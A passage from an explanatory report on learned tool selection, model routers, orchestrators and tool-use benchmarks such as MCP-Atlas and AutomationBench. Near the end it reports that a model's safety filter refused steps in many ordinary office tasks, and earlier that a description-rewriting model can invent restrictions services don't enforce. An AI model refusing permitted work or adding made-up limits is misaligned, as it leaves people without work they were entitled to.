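Even the smallest trained model reached 37.6%. Imitation produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning added about five points for the 8B model. Reinforcement learning alone reached 35.7%. Replacing the selection stage with BM25's top result lowered the score by about 13 points.

For a company whose tools keep changing, how well a model transfers to new tools matters more than any of these scores. Zhou and colleagues tested the same models on four other catalogues without retraining them.

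| Catalogue | Tools searched at once | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-4-Maverick, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G2, more online services | 11,474 | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla, machine-learning models | 43–907 | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT, tools for maths, tables and images | 180–525 | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench, everyday and media tasks | 23–40 | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

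Training helped on all four, so the model had learned more than one catalogue's contents. The evidence is better for selection than for planning. Every request in Gorilla and CRAFT needs a single tool, so those tests skipped the planning stage. G2 does require planning, but its tools come from the same marketplace as the training tools. On TaskBench, where both the planning and the subject matter were new, Maverick did better by searching without a plan. (TaskBench has only 103 requests, so the gap is about eight of them.)

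All three trained models scored higher, without further training, when Zhou and colleagues replaced BM25 with COLT, an embedding retriever trained on ToolBench. A company could therefore improve its retriever and the model that selects tools independently.

The procedure treats substeps as independent and allows one tool for each, so it can't use one tool's result to decide what to search for next. If a ticket service turned out to need station codes, as in Liu and colleagues' train example, the agent would discover this only after the selection was finished and would have to start another one.

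The researchers also filtered the correct answers, keeping a tool only if someone could identify it from the request itself, through a shared word or a paraphrase. This removed arbitrary answers, but it may also have removed supporting tools, such as a code lookup that the user wouldn't think to mention. The filtering eliminated about a tenth of the test requests entirely.

The comparison with Maverick favors the small models somewhat. Maverick dates from April 2025, and Zhou and colleagues tested no newer large model. The small models had also trained on about 20,000 requests from the same dataset, so they had learned what its answer key tends to include, while Maverick was given at most a few examples. The best model still failed on 58.5% of requests. Some of the tool choices counted as failures may be acceptable, since the answer key comes from one recorded solution per request and many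 tools overlap. Even so, a company couldn't rely on this model alone to decide which tools to show its agent.

### Searching again

In *ToolSearcher* (September 2026), Dai, Song and colleagues trained small Qwen models to revise their search for tools as they go. The models can search a catalogue of about 16,000 tools up to eight times per request, reading five descriptions each time. If the first results show that a tool needs another input, the model can search for a tool that provides it.

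The reward applies GRPO's comparison between attempts to individual searches. If two of five attempts find a currency converter, the search that first found it gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about 1.22. If all five find it, the advantage is zero. The final choice earns credit only if the searches found every needed tool, so the model gains nothing from a lucky guess. For the first 30% of the training data, the model could search only one category at a time, which forced it to choose among similar tools.

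After training, exact-match success rose from 4.6% to 27.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.9% to 31.6% for Qwen3-4B. The 7B model had struggled more with choosing tools than with finding them. Before training, its searches found 72% of the needed tools, but its answers included only 11% of them. After training, its searches found 68% and its answers included 51%.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Dai and colleagues tested recent large models. GPT-5.5 scored 33.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 36.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 38.8%, all without special training. A trained model with four billion parameters came close to but did not beat them. These figures aren't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 41.5%, which comes from a much smaller catalogue with filtered answers. The low scores of such capable models suggest that the answer key rejects some reasonable choices.

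Of the two small models, Qwen2.5-7B benefited more from the elaborate reward. Search-R1, which rewards only the final result, brought Qwen3-4B to 30.7%, less than a point below ToolSearcher, but brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 15.2%.

Better selection also helped agents finish more tasks. Dai and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 APIs. Their models chose the tools, and GPT-5 mini used them to carry out the tasks. GPT-5 mini completed 15.2% of tasks when the untrained 4B model chose the tools and 37.2% when the trained model did.

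### Rewriting the descriptions

Every method so far depends on the tools' descriptions, which people usually write for other programmers. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, give the example of a tool that "fetches the year a particular scientific work was published". Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of a publication. Once the description asked for the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call worked.

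Guo and colleagues at the software company Intuit trained a model with four billion parameters to make such improvements. At first, many of its training examples included a summary of how agents had succeeded or failed with the tool. Fewer and fewer of the later examples did, so the model learned to anticipate problems from the original description and argument format alone. It can therefore rewrite the description of a tool that no agent has tried.

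With GPT-4.1 as the agent and tools that were not in the training data, the new descriptions raised success on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. On single-step requests, success rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%, and prompting a model with general writing guidelines did slightly better, at 61.6%. The advantage grew as more tools were added. Averaged over tests with up to 150 extra tools, success on multi-step requests was 61% higher in relative terms than with the original descriptions. Most of the extra tools were chosen at random from other categories, and such tools are easier to reject than similar ones.

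The rewriting model can also invent restrictions, such as a range of allowed values that the service doesn't enforce. Guo and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. An agent given a false restriction may avoid a tool that would have worked.

Ghoshal and colleagues' system, JTPRO, learns from the agent's actual mistakes instead. It runs the agent on requests with known correct calls, has a model diagnose the errors, and edits both the tool descriptions and the agent's general instructions. It keeps an edit only if results improve. In one case, the agent confused `get_all_countries` with `get_countries_list`, so JTPRO added a note that the second was for questions about investing. With 1,036 tools, GPT-5 chose correctly 78.7% of the time after the edits, up from 67.7%.

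Clearer descriptions also reduce errors in arguments, which a retriever cannot fix. On a set of 124 business tools, GPT-5 chose the right tool about 94% of the time but got the whole call right only about 70% of the time. JTPRO raised the rate of fully correct calls to about 85%. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to descriptions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

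### What people still set by hand

JTPRO needs labelled examples. For the 124 business tools, the smallest version of the experiment used one training and one validation example per tool, so the work grows with the number of tools, as it does with scripts. But labelling two calls is far less work than writing and maintaining a script, and the improved description can help with requests that nobody labelled. Guo and colleagues' approach needs no labelled calls for new tools, but it starts from the argument formats that each tool's developers wrote.

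Zhou and colleagues' models transferred without retraining, but the researchers still had to adjust the search settings. They used a minimum BM25 score of 3 for most catalogues, 2 for CRAFT and 0 for TaskBench, while COLT needed a different scale. On their main test, success rose as the selecting model received more candidates, up to 20, and then stopped rising.

People also decide which tools go into the catalogue, and better search can't find a tool that isn't there, such as the ordering tool missing from the ServiceNow catalogue. A single general tool, like the one Bechard and colleagues tried, removes the choice among tools, but the model then has to know the platform's operations or look them up. On an unfamiliar platform, it still has to search for the right operations.

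## Can a learned router choose between models?

An agent's tool catalogue can include other models, each with a description of its strengths. A company that pays for several models therefore faces much the same choice as an agent with several tools. It can leave that choice to a router, a component that picks a model for each request.

Tools mostly do different jobs, so a wrong choice usually fails outright, but models overlap in what they can do. Nearly any model could attempt the travel-budget question, and several might get it right, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. A router has to estimate each model's chance of success and weigh it against that model's price.

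### The basic rule

For a request x, the router picks the model m with the highest value of:

```
p(m, x) − λ × c(m, x)
```

Here p is the predicted quality, usually the probability that the model answers correctly, and c is the expected cost in dollars. λ sets how much quality the company will give up to save a dollar, so cost doesn't matter when λ is zero. If a correct answer is worth $0.50 to the company, λ is 1/0.50, or 2, and an extra cent is worth paying if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points.

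Suppose a cheap model costs $0.01 per request and a strong one costs $0.10. With λ at 2, the router chooses the strong model only if it is at least 18 percentage points more likely to succeed. A request with a predicted success rate of 95% on the cheap model and 97% on the strong one therefore goes to the cheap model, while a request with predicted rates of 20% and 70% goes to the strong one.

Costs are fairly easy to predict, so a router's value depends mostly on how well it estimates p, the probability that a model will solve a given request. If the cheap model solves 70% of requests, and the strong one solves those and another 20% of requests, then using the strong model helps only with that 20%.

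| Method | Sent to the strong model | Solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheap model | 0% | 70% | $0.010 |
| Random routing | 30% | 76% | $0.037 |
| Perfect routing | 30% | 90% | $0.037 |
| Always the strong model | 100% | 90% | $0.100 |

A perfect router here sends the strong model every request that the cheap model would fail. (A router that also recognised the 10% of requests that neither model can solve would leave those with the cheap model and spend only $0.028.) Random routing costs 63% less than always using the strong model, so a low bill doesn't show that a router works. A router's skill can add at most 14 points, the difference between random and perfect routing.

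A real router falls somewhere in between. If it sends 30% of requests to the strong model, including three-quarters of those that only the strong model can solve, it solves 85% of all requests. The company then does better with the router than with either model alone if a correct answer is worth between $0.18 and $1.26. It does better always using the cheap model below that range and always using the strong one above it.

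### Rules, cascades and dispatchers

The simplest router is a hand-written rule. *Smart routing for AI applications* (Lambert, 2026) describes rules that use information attached to a request before any model reads it. For instance, a company might send every request from its payroll form to a cheap model. Like other scripts, such a rule is limited because somebody has to know which requests are easy.

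A cascade calls the cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the answer looks wrong. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, tried a series of models this way. With a perfect checker, a cascade in the example above would solve 90% of requests for $0.040, because every request goes to the cheap model and 30% also go to the strong one. If the checker missed a quarter of the wrong answers, the cascade would solve 85% for about $0.033. A cascade bases its choice on an actual answer instead of a prediction from the question, but users with hard requests have to wait for two models.

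RouteLLM (2024) trained a router on preference data, which shows which of two answers people preferred. HuggingGPT (2023) used ChatGPT, a language model, as the dispatcher. ChatGPT split a request into subtasks, picked models from the Hugging Face library for each based on their descriptions, and combined the results. Adding a new model required only a description, with no retraining.

*LLMRouter* (2026) describes another, very simple method, the nearest-neighbour router. It finds the stored requests most similar to the new one and picks the model that most often did best on them.

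### Learned routers against simple baselines

Nearest-neighbour routing is hard to beat. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five sets of requests, ignoring cost. The nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95% and the best method 77.01%. Even the best routers fell between 10.6 and 29.4 points short of a router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one.

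Some of that shortfall could be luck, since one of many models may guess right on a question it can't reliably answer. Lu and colleagues checked this on one set of requests by asking each model ten times per request and taking the majority result. The score for perfect choice fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the shortfall.

Their explanation is that routers learn which models are strong overall but not which one will solve a particular request. This fits the results on RouterBench, one of the five sets, where requests that few models could solve made up 13% of the total but 64% of the shortfall. Increasing the number of labelled requests from about 23,000 to 302,000, using larger encoders and fine-tuning them together raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. *LLM Router* (2026) similarly tested over 1,300 configurations and found that the more elaborate designs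 brought no gain distinguishable from noise.

For a company, the more useful comparison is between a router and a single good model. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested routers on a pool of 20 small models with about seven billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 |
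| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.9 |
| Best model for each test set, picked in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Perfect choice for each request | 91.6 |

The best router scored four points higher than the best single model, but another learned router, RouterDC, scored 61.3, which is worse than using the best single model for every request. Avengers, which groups similar requests and needs no neural-network training of its own, did slightly worse than a fixed table that assigns one model to each test set. Someone writing such a table in practice won't have the results in advance, but a short list that sends mathematics to one model and code to another could probably capture much of what these routers learn. So far, choosing between models is a poor example of learning overtaking hand-written rules.

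Li and colleagues also tested 13 leading models from eight providers, this time counting cost. Several recent routers, including OpenRouter's commercial one, failed to beat the best single model or to reliably save money without losing accuracy. Adding models to the pool helped less and less, and choosing a few models carefully helped more than enlarging the pool.

Neither comparison shows what happens when a new model comes out. A classifier trained to choose among ten models cannot choose an eleventh, and a nearest-neighbour router has no results for the new model until someone runs it on the stored requests. The best evidence comes from a test in which *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changed the set of models available to a learned router called MasRouter. Adding a third model lowered MasRouter's average score by 7.8 points, and swapping in a mathematics specialist while giving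 more detailed model descriptions lowered it by 9.0. In the published settings, some of the models also had less room for text than before, which may explain part of the loss. But a system that read the models' descriptions improved under the same conditions.

### A small model in charge of large ones

That system was an orchestrator. A router only makes one choice, while an orchestrator also divides up the task, writes the instructions for each model and decides how to use the answers.

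Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained an eight-billion-parameter orchestrator from Qwen3-8B. It runs as an agent for up to 50 turns and can call web search, a code interpreter, specialist models for mathematics and code, and large general models such as GPT-5. To describe each model, the researchers ran it on ten sample tasks and had another model summarise the results. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, mentions its strength in biology and its trouble with exact chemical names.

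The orchestrator was trained because prompting alone gave lopsided choices. In a trial on 300 hard questions, models were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 73% of the time, and GPT-5 picked either itself or GPT-5 mini 98% of the time.

Training used GRPO, with a reward that combines several aims:

```
wrong answer:  reward = 0
right answer:  reward = w_right + w_cost × s_cost + w_speed × s_speed + ...
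```

The scores s run from 0 for the worst attempt in the group to 1 for the best, and the weights w reflect what the user wants. Further terms reward calls to tools the user prefers, such as a local search that keeps confidential data inside the company. Suppose w_right is 1, w_cost is 0.5 and speed doesn't matter. Two attempts get the right answer, for 5 and 25 cents, and a third gets it wrong for 1 cent. The rewards are 1.42, 1.00 and 0. A wrong answer earns nothing even if it is cheap, so an expensive right answer never scores below it, as could happen if every call carried a flat penalty.

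Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the orchestrator couldn't just memorise which tools to prefer. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), FRAMES (questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations that need tool calls). Costs are averages over the first two tests.

| Model in charge | Other models in the catalogue? | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task |
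|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | $0.302 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | $0.178 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6% | 72.8% | 76.8% | $0.525 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | $0.276 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as orchestrator | Yes | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | $0.092 |

The untrained Qwen3-8B already did well because it could hand most of the work to GPT-5. Training added six to eight points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The trained orchestrator called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, down from 6.0 before training.

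The router's lead over GPT-5 alone is only two or three points. That lead is doubtful on τ²-Bench, where OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 but Su and colleagues measured only 77.7%. The cost saving is much larger and more convincing. They didn't test the effect of removing individual parts of the reward, so it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from the cost term.

The orchestrator's skill at choosing between models carried over to models absent from its training. With a catalogue that included Claude Opus 4.1 and other new models, but not GPT-5, it scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam at $0.348 per task. GPT-5, choosing from the same catalogue, scored 16.4% at $0.813. But without GPT-5, the strongest model it had been able to call, the orchestrator's score fell by 15 points. Changing the price list made almost no difference.

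### Writing the whole plan first

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with seven billion parameters developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI. The model, called the Conductor, writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any work starts. Each step names a worker model, gives it an instruction, and lists which earlier answers it may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor had one model devise an algorithm and another turn it into Python.

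The Conductor's reward is 0 for a plan the software can't read, 0.5 for a readable plan that leads to a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer. It has no cost term. Training took only 960 problems and two graphics processors. On hard programming problems, the Conductor learned to use Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as planners and to have GPT-5 write the final code.

Nielsen and colleagues ran the tests both with the workers limited to short answers and minimal reasoning and with the workers allowed to reason at length.

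| Test | Best worker, short limits | Conductor, short limits | Best worker, full reasoning | Conductor, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5% | 64.3% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 46.7% | 66.7% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.3% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 37.9% |

The Conductor scored higher in every comparison, but its lead was much smaller when the workers could reason freely. AIME has 30 questions, so a gain of 2.5 points there is less than one question. Perhaps the Conductor's plans mostly supply reasoning that a strong model can do itself, given enough time.

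Under the short limits, the Conductor averaged 72.4% across four tests at a cost of about 2.4 cents per question. MasRouter averaged 56.9% for 1.3 cents, and RouterDC 52.4% for 0.6 cents. Mixture-of-Agents, a fixed design in which several models answer and another combines the results, reached 62.1% for 4.9 cents. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the Conductor scored 93.1% for 0.9 cents, while GPT-5 scored 91.3% for 1.4 cents when asked five times. Asking GPT-5 once gave 89.8%, presumably for about a fifth of the price of five calls. For easy questions, the Conductor therefore costs roughly three times as much as one call to a good model and scores about three points higher.

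Choosing the right models was apparently easier for the Conductor than writing good instructions for them. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller version with three billion parameters, and it ended up choosing the same workers in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger one still scored higher on programming, which they attribute to better-written instructions.

After a short round of extra training with random subsets of the workers, the Conductor could combine downloadable models well enough to beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the short limits. Another short round produced a version that could call itself, read the first result and plan again. This raised its BigCodeBench score from 37.8% to 40.0%, with less than twice as many calls.

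### One milestone at a time

A plan written in advance can't account for what the workers find. E³-ORCH, from Monash University, sets one milestone, plans the steps towards it, runs independent steps at the same time, and reads the results before setting the next milestone. Asked which bishop at a cardinal's consecration never became pope, it identified the cardinal from a museum's catalogue number, then found the bishops, then checked each one.

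With a single reward at the end, a good early decision can get the blame for a later mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore go back to a milestone or plan, replace it, and run the rest of the task again. Every alternative starts from the same history, so differences in the results say more about the decision itself. Each decision gets three rewards:

```
performance  = probability that its success rate beats that of a decision
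               that failed in all of the same number of runs
cost         = (average cost of the alternatives − its own cost) / standard deviation
completeness = 1 if the output is well formed and can be run, otherwise 0
```

The performance reward depends partly on how much evidence there is. A decision that led to success in one of two runs scores 0.80, while one that led to success in two of four scores 0.92. Training scales the three rewards separately and combines them with weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1.

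The orchestrator has seven billion parameters, and during training its workers were two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. For the main test, Liu and colleagues replaced them with GPT-5 mini. The system then scored 63.8% on AIME 2025 and 26.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 61.5% and 24.1% for the best rival orchestrator. GPT-5 mini working alone with the same tools scored 45.1% and 16.8%.

They also tested the design with parts removed, keeping the original workers. The table shows the average score for each kind of task. The number in brackets is the output tokens per task, in thousands, weighted by the workers' prices.

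| Version | Mathematics | Household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.3 (6.2) | 66.5 (3.3) | 14.2 (10.4) |
| No cost reward | 50.6 (11.3) | 65.1 (5.7) | 13.5 (12.9) |
| Separate attempts, no shared history | 48.8 (7.8) | 62.3 (4.4) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| One plan, no milestones | 46.3 (8.5) | 60.7 (6.1) | 10.3 (13.2) |

Without the cost reward, token use rose by 24% to 82% and scores fell slightly. Removing the milestones hurt results the most overall. Without the completeness reward, the share of plans that could run fell from 95.4% to 60.4%.

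The evidence for the savings is weaker than the evidence for the scores. The "cheap" and "strong" workers were the same model with different limits on text, and the researchers set the strong worker's price at twice the cheap one's. The token counts also leave out the orchestrator's own output. Liu and colleagues assume that the workers' listed abilities and prices are accurate and stable, so the system did not have to handle misleading descriptions.

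### Automatic choice in products

Most people first used a router in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a system that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switching broke on the first day and made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Many users also wanted their old models back. Within about a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December 2025 it stopped automatic switching for free users, who then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

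Companies still sell routers that choose a model automatically. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 2026) advises customers to measure cost and quality on their own workload, which is sensible because an average score is a poor guide to results on one company's requests. Cloudflare released a router in October 2026 that rates each request by its complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own test, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Practitioners asked how reliable the rating of stakes would remain over a long agent session. For example, a request to tidy some files may look harmless at first, but the agent could later reach the company's only copy of its accounts.

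*Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* (Perez, 2026) explains why the software company Manifest dropped its own router. Perez no longer believes in routing and recommends a single proven model for most uses.

### Is routing only about cost?

If one model is at least as good as the others on nearly everything, a router can save money but can't improve the answers. This is the case in the worked example, where the strong model solves everything the cheap one does. The test of 13 leading models mostly supports this view of current routers, since several routers couldn't beat the best single model even with a dozen others available.

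The models do have different strengths, though. In the full-reasoning tests of the Conductor's workers, GPT-5 was best at competition programming, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at science and at BigCodeBench's practical programming tasks. Choosing the best of the 20 small models for each question would have scored more than 23 points higher than the best single model. Routers given only the question have captured very little of that gain so far. Lu and colleagues suggest also giving the router part of each model's attempt before it chooses, which would make it more like a cascade.

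The case that orchestrators improve quality is stronger, though they don't do so mainly by picking models. Much of their gain seems to come from dividing the work and writing good instructions, which can help even when every worker is the same model. Liu and colleagues list Claude Code's agent teams among the products that now coordinate several agents, but add that such systems still rely largely on hand-written logic and prompts.

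When a company decides whether to use a router, the loss from a failed task matters more than the price of the models. Cloudflare's figures imply that its router is worth using only if a completed task is worth less than about seven times the cost of an attempt with Claude Opus 5.5. If an attempt costs $0.30, the limit is about $2. Many classification jobs are worth less than that, but a repaired program rarely is. Eisele makes the same point about coding assistants in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*: repeated explanations and corrections can cancel the savings from a cheaper model and take up the programmer's time. Eisele would rather compare the cost of reaching an acceptable change, and wants to be able to step in when the automatic choice gets stuck.

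## How reliable is learned tool use now?

An agent that replaces a script has to get the same task right repeatedly, but unlike a script, it may succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical data. An average success rate doesn't show how much its results vary, so some tests now measure consistency separately.

### Succeeding every time

The measure is pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, credit it to τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

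```
pass^k = p^k
```

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is over 99.99%, so a score based on the best of several attempts can be high even if the agent often fails.

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run the agent n times, count the successes c, and calculate:

```
pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)
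```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. For nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, it gives 126/252, or 50%. Raising the measured 90% success rate to the fifth power would give 59%, but with so few runs that shortcut overstates consistency on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

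The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. In practice, an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, because the failure suggests the task is hard for it. For example, a hypothetical erratic agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has the same average as a steady one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

| Agent | Average success | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
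|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 90% | 43% | over 99.99% |
| Steady | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If an agent fails the same tasks each time, a company can learn which ones they are and keep scripts or people for them. This doesn't work with an erratic agent, because it could fail at any task on any day.

Wan and colleagues, who work at the API software company Postman, ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. Each model solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4 mini was the least consistent, solving about 68% of tasks in an average run but only 42% in all five.

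The leading models were close to the steady agent, with a pass^5 only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average success rate. A model that averaged 88% and failed at random would have solved 53% of tasks five times in a row.

These runs used simulated software that started in the same state each time, with the same wording in every request. Real users and services vary more, so agents are probably less consistent in practice than in this test.

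Repeated attempts can make up for inconsistency if something can check the results and a failed attempt does no harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, solved more tasks at least once than any other model in the test. On the longest tasks it cost less than a cent per attempt, compared with 17 cents for GPT-5.5. But an agent that emails customers or places orders can't try five times and keep the best result.

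### Do errors multiply over a long task?

Many people expect agents to fail at long tasks because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, an agent has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing a 20-step task. This assumes that errors are independent and that any error ends the task in failure. If the agent noticed and corrected half of its errors, its chance would rise to 60%.

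Wan and colleagues tested the prediction directly. Each of their tasks begins with a failed API call and its error message. In one, a nightly job can't fetch a reading because its login token has expired. The agent has to renew the token and find the current address for the reading, since an outdated address still works but returns a different number. The researchers gave the models these tasks one at a time and in chains of up to 20, where earlier work can affect later steps.

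Models solved 92.9% of the single tasks and 74.4% of the 20-part chains. Independent errors would have produced a success rate of only 41.4% on those chains. (The figures leave out two of the eleven simulated environments, where no model ever solved the full chain. Including them lowers the chain result to 60.9%.)

Part of the 33-point gap comes from the grading. The checker tests only the last part of a chain and any earlier parts its result depends on, so an agent can skip some of the others. Successful runs on the 20-part chains typically took 14 calls, fewer than one per part. Wan and colleagues think the rest of the gap reflects real skill, because a model that copes with the early parts of an environment tends to cope with the later ones.

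Long tasks are therefore harder, but multiplying single-step success rates can greatly exaggerate how much harder. The size of the error is uncertain because the comparison covers only nine environments and the researchers didn't separate the two explanations.

### What the main tests measure

Tests of tool use differ in what they count as success, which affects the scores at least as much as the number of tools does.

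| Test | Tasks | Size | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench family | Customer service with a simulated customer and company rules | Four subject areas | The final database matches the intended one |
| MCP-Atlas | Questions that need several look-ups | 36 servers, 220 tools, 1,000 tasks | The answer contains at least 75% of the required facts |
| AutomationBench | Office work across several applications | 47 simulated applications, over 600 private tasks | Every check on the final data passes |
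| APIFlow-Bench | Repairing and finishing failed API jobs | 13 simulated environments, 467 tasks | The final data and the answer are both right |
| Toolathlon | Work in real software | 32 servers, 604 tools, 108 tasks | A checking program written for the task passes |

The τ-bench family began with shops and airlines. It has since added telephone support, where the customer also has to take some steps, and banking, where the agent has to search a large collection of documents. Each task uses only one application.

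Toolathlon has more tools than MCP-Atlas but far fewer tasks, because people have to write a separate checker for each task. With 108 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models on human-written questions that don't name any tool. Each question needs three to six tool calls, usually to more than one server, and in about a third of them the next call depends on an earlier result. The model sees 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 that look plausible but aren't needed. In January 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks.

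By late October, the leaderboard kept by Scale AI, the company behind the test, showed 88.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and 87.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Scale AI changed the test's settings in April, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Opus 4.5 scores 69.8% under the new settings, so the like-for-like gain is about 18 points. That is still a large gain, since the best model's failure rate fell from 30% to 12% in less than a year.

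An agent can pass an MCP-Atlas task without giving a complete answer. If five employees had exceeded the travel budget and the task was to name them, an agent that found four would cover 80% of the facts and pass. The tasks also only require agents to read data, not to send messages or change records, where a mistake would be harder to undo.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is stricter on both points. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications, and they based the tasks on the kinds of work its customers bring. The agent searches about 500 API endpoints (addresses that accept particular requests) and changes data in simulated versions of real products. The checker examines only the resulting data, not the agent's account of what it did, and fails the whole task if one record is wrong.

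An example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* shows how much can go wrong. A salesperson asks the agent to mark the Meridian Corp deal as won and notify the right team. The records contain three companies with similar names. The deal is in euros, and a spreadsheet lists an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30. An email that the request doesn't mention contains the rule for choosing the team and an instruction to notify support if the customer has a serious open complaint. The complaint is filed under the customer's parent company. Three of the six checks test whether the agent also notified the wrong teams.

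In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of these tasks. By early December, the best scores in the six business areas ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. The test had reached version 1.0.6 by then. Corrections to faulty tasks may explain some of the rise, but a change this large must mostly come from better models.

AutomationBench scores started low partly because Shepard and Salimans deliberately made tasks harder when models found them too easy, adding irrelevant records, similar names and conflicting rules. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. AutomationBench therefore measures difficult office work, and its scores are a poor guide to how often an agent fails at routine requests.

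### One model, several scores

The April change to MCP-Atlas shows how much a score depends on the harness. Scale AI kept the same tasks but improved the model that judges the answers, added retries for tools that fail temporarily, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls.

| Model | January settings | Settings since April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% |
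| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| o3-pro | 43.6% | 44.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 16 points, while o3-pro gained one. Opus had led Gemini by eight points, but the two tied on the new scores. The models' reasoning settings may also have changed. Comparing Gemini's new score with Opus's old one would show an eight-point lead for Gemini that doesn't exist under either set of settings.

AutomationBench results come in two main forms. Artificial Analysis runs Zapier's private tasks but gives partial credit for the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a business rule. Its *AutomationBench-AA* gave Gemini 4 Carbon 77.8% in late November. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a chart from Anthropic in which the same model scores 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%.

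Carbon's lower figure is consistent with Zapier's all-or-nothing scoring, since Carbon's results in individual business areas under that scoring are similar to it. Carbon's 2.5-point lead over Fable is weak evidence that Carbon is better, unless both models ran on the same version of the test with the same settings.

A score sometimes reflects the work of two models. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Zapier tested the previous version, Fable 5.1, the safety filter refused steps in many ordinary office tasks. Claude Opus 5 took over on about 40% of the tasks, and the combined score of 31.4% includes those tasks.

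Developers often leave out the details readers need to spot such differences. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish scores for coding agents with very little information about the harness, instructions and tools. The safest comparisons are between models that one organisation tested at the same time in the same harness.

### How agents fail

No single test measures every type of failure, so the figures below come from three tests and have different denominators. The MCP-Atlas figures are shares of failed tasks, averaged over 13 models. The APIFlow-Bench figures are agents' failure rates on tasks built around a particular skill, although some of those failures may have had other causes.

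| Failure | Measured rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
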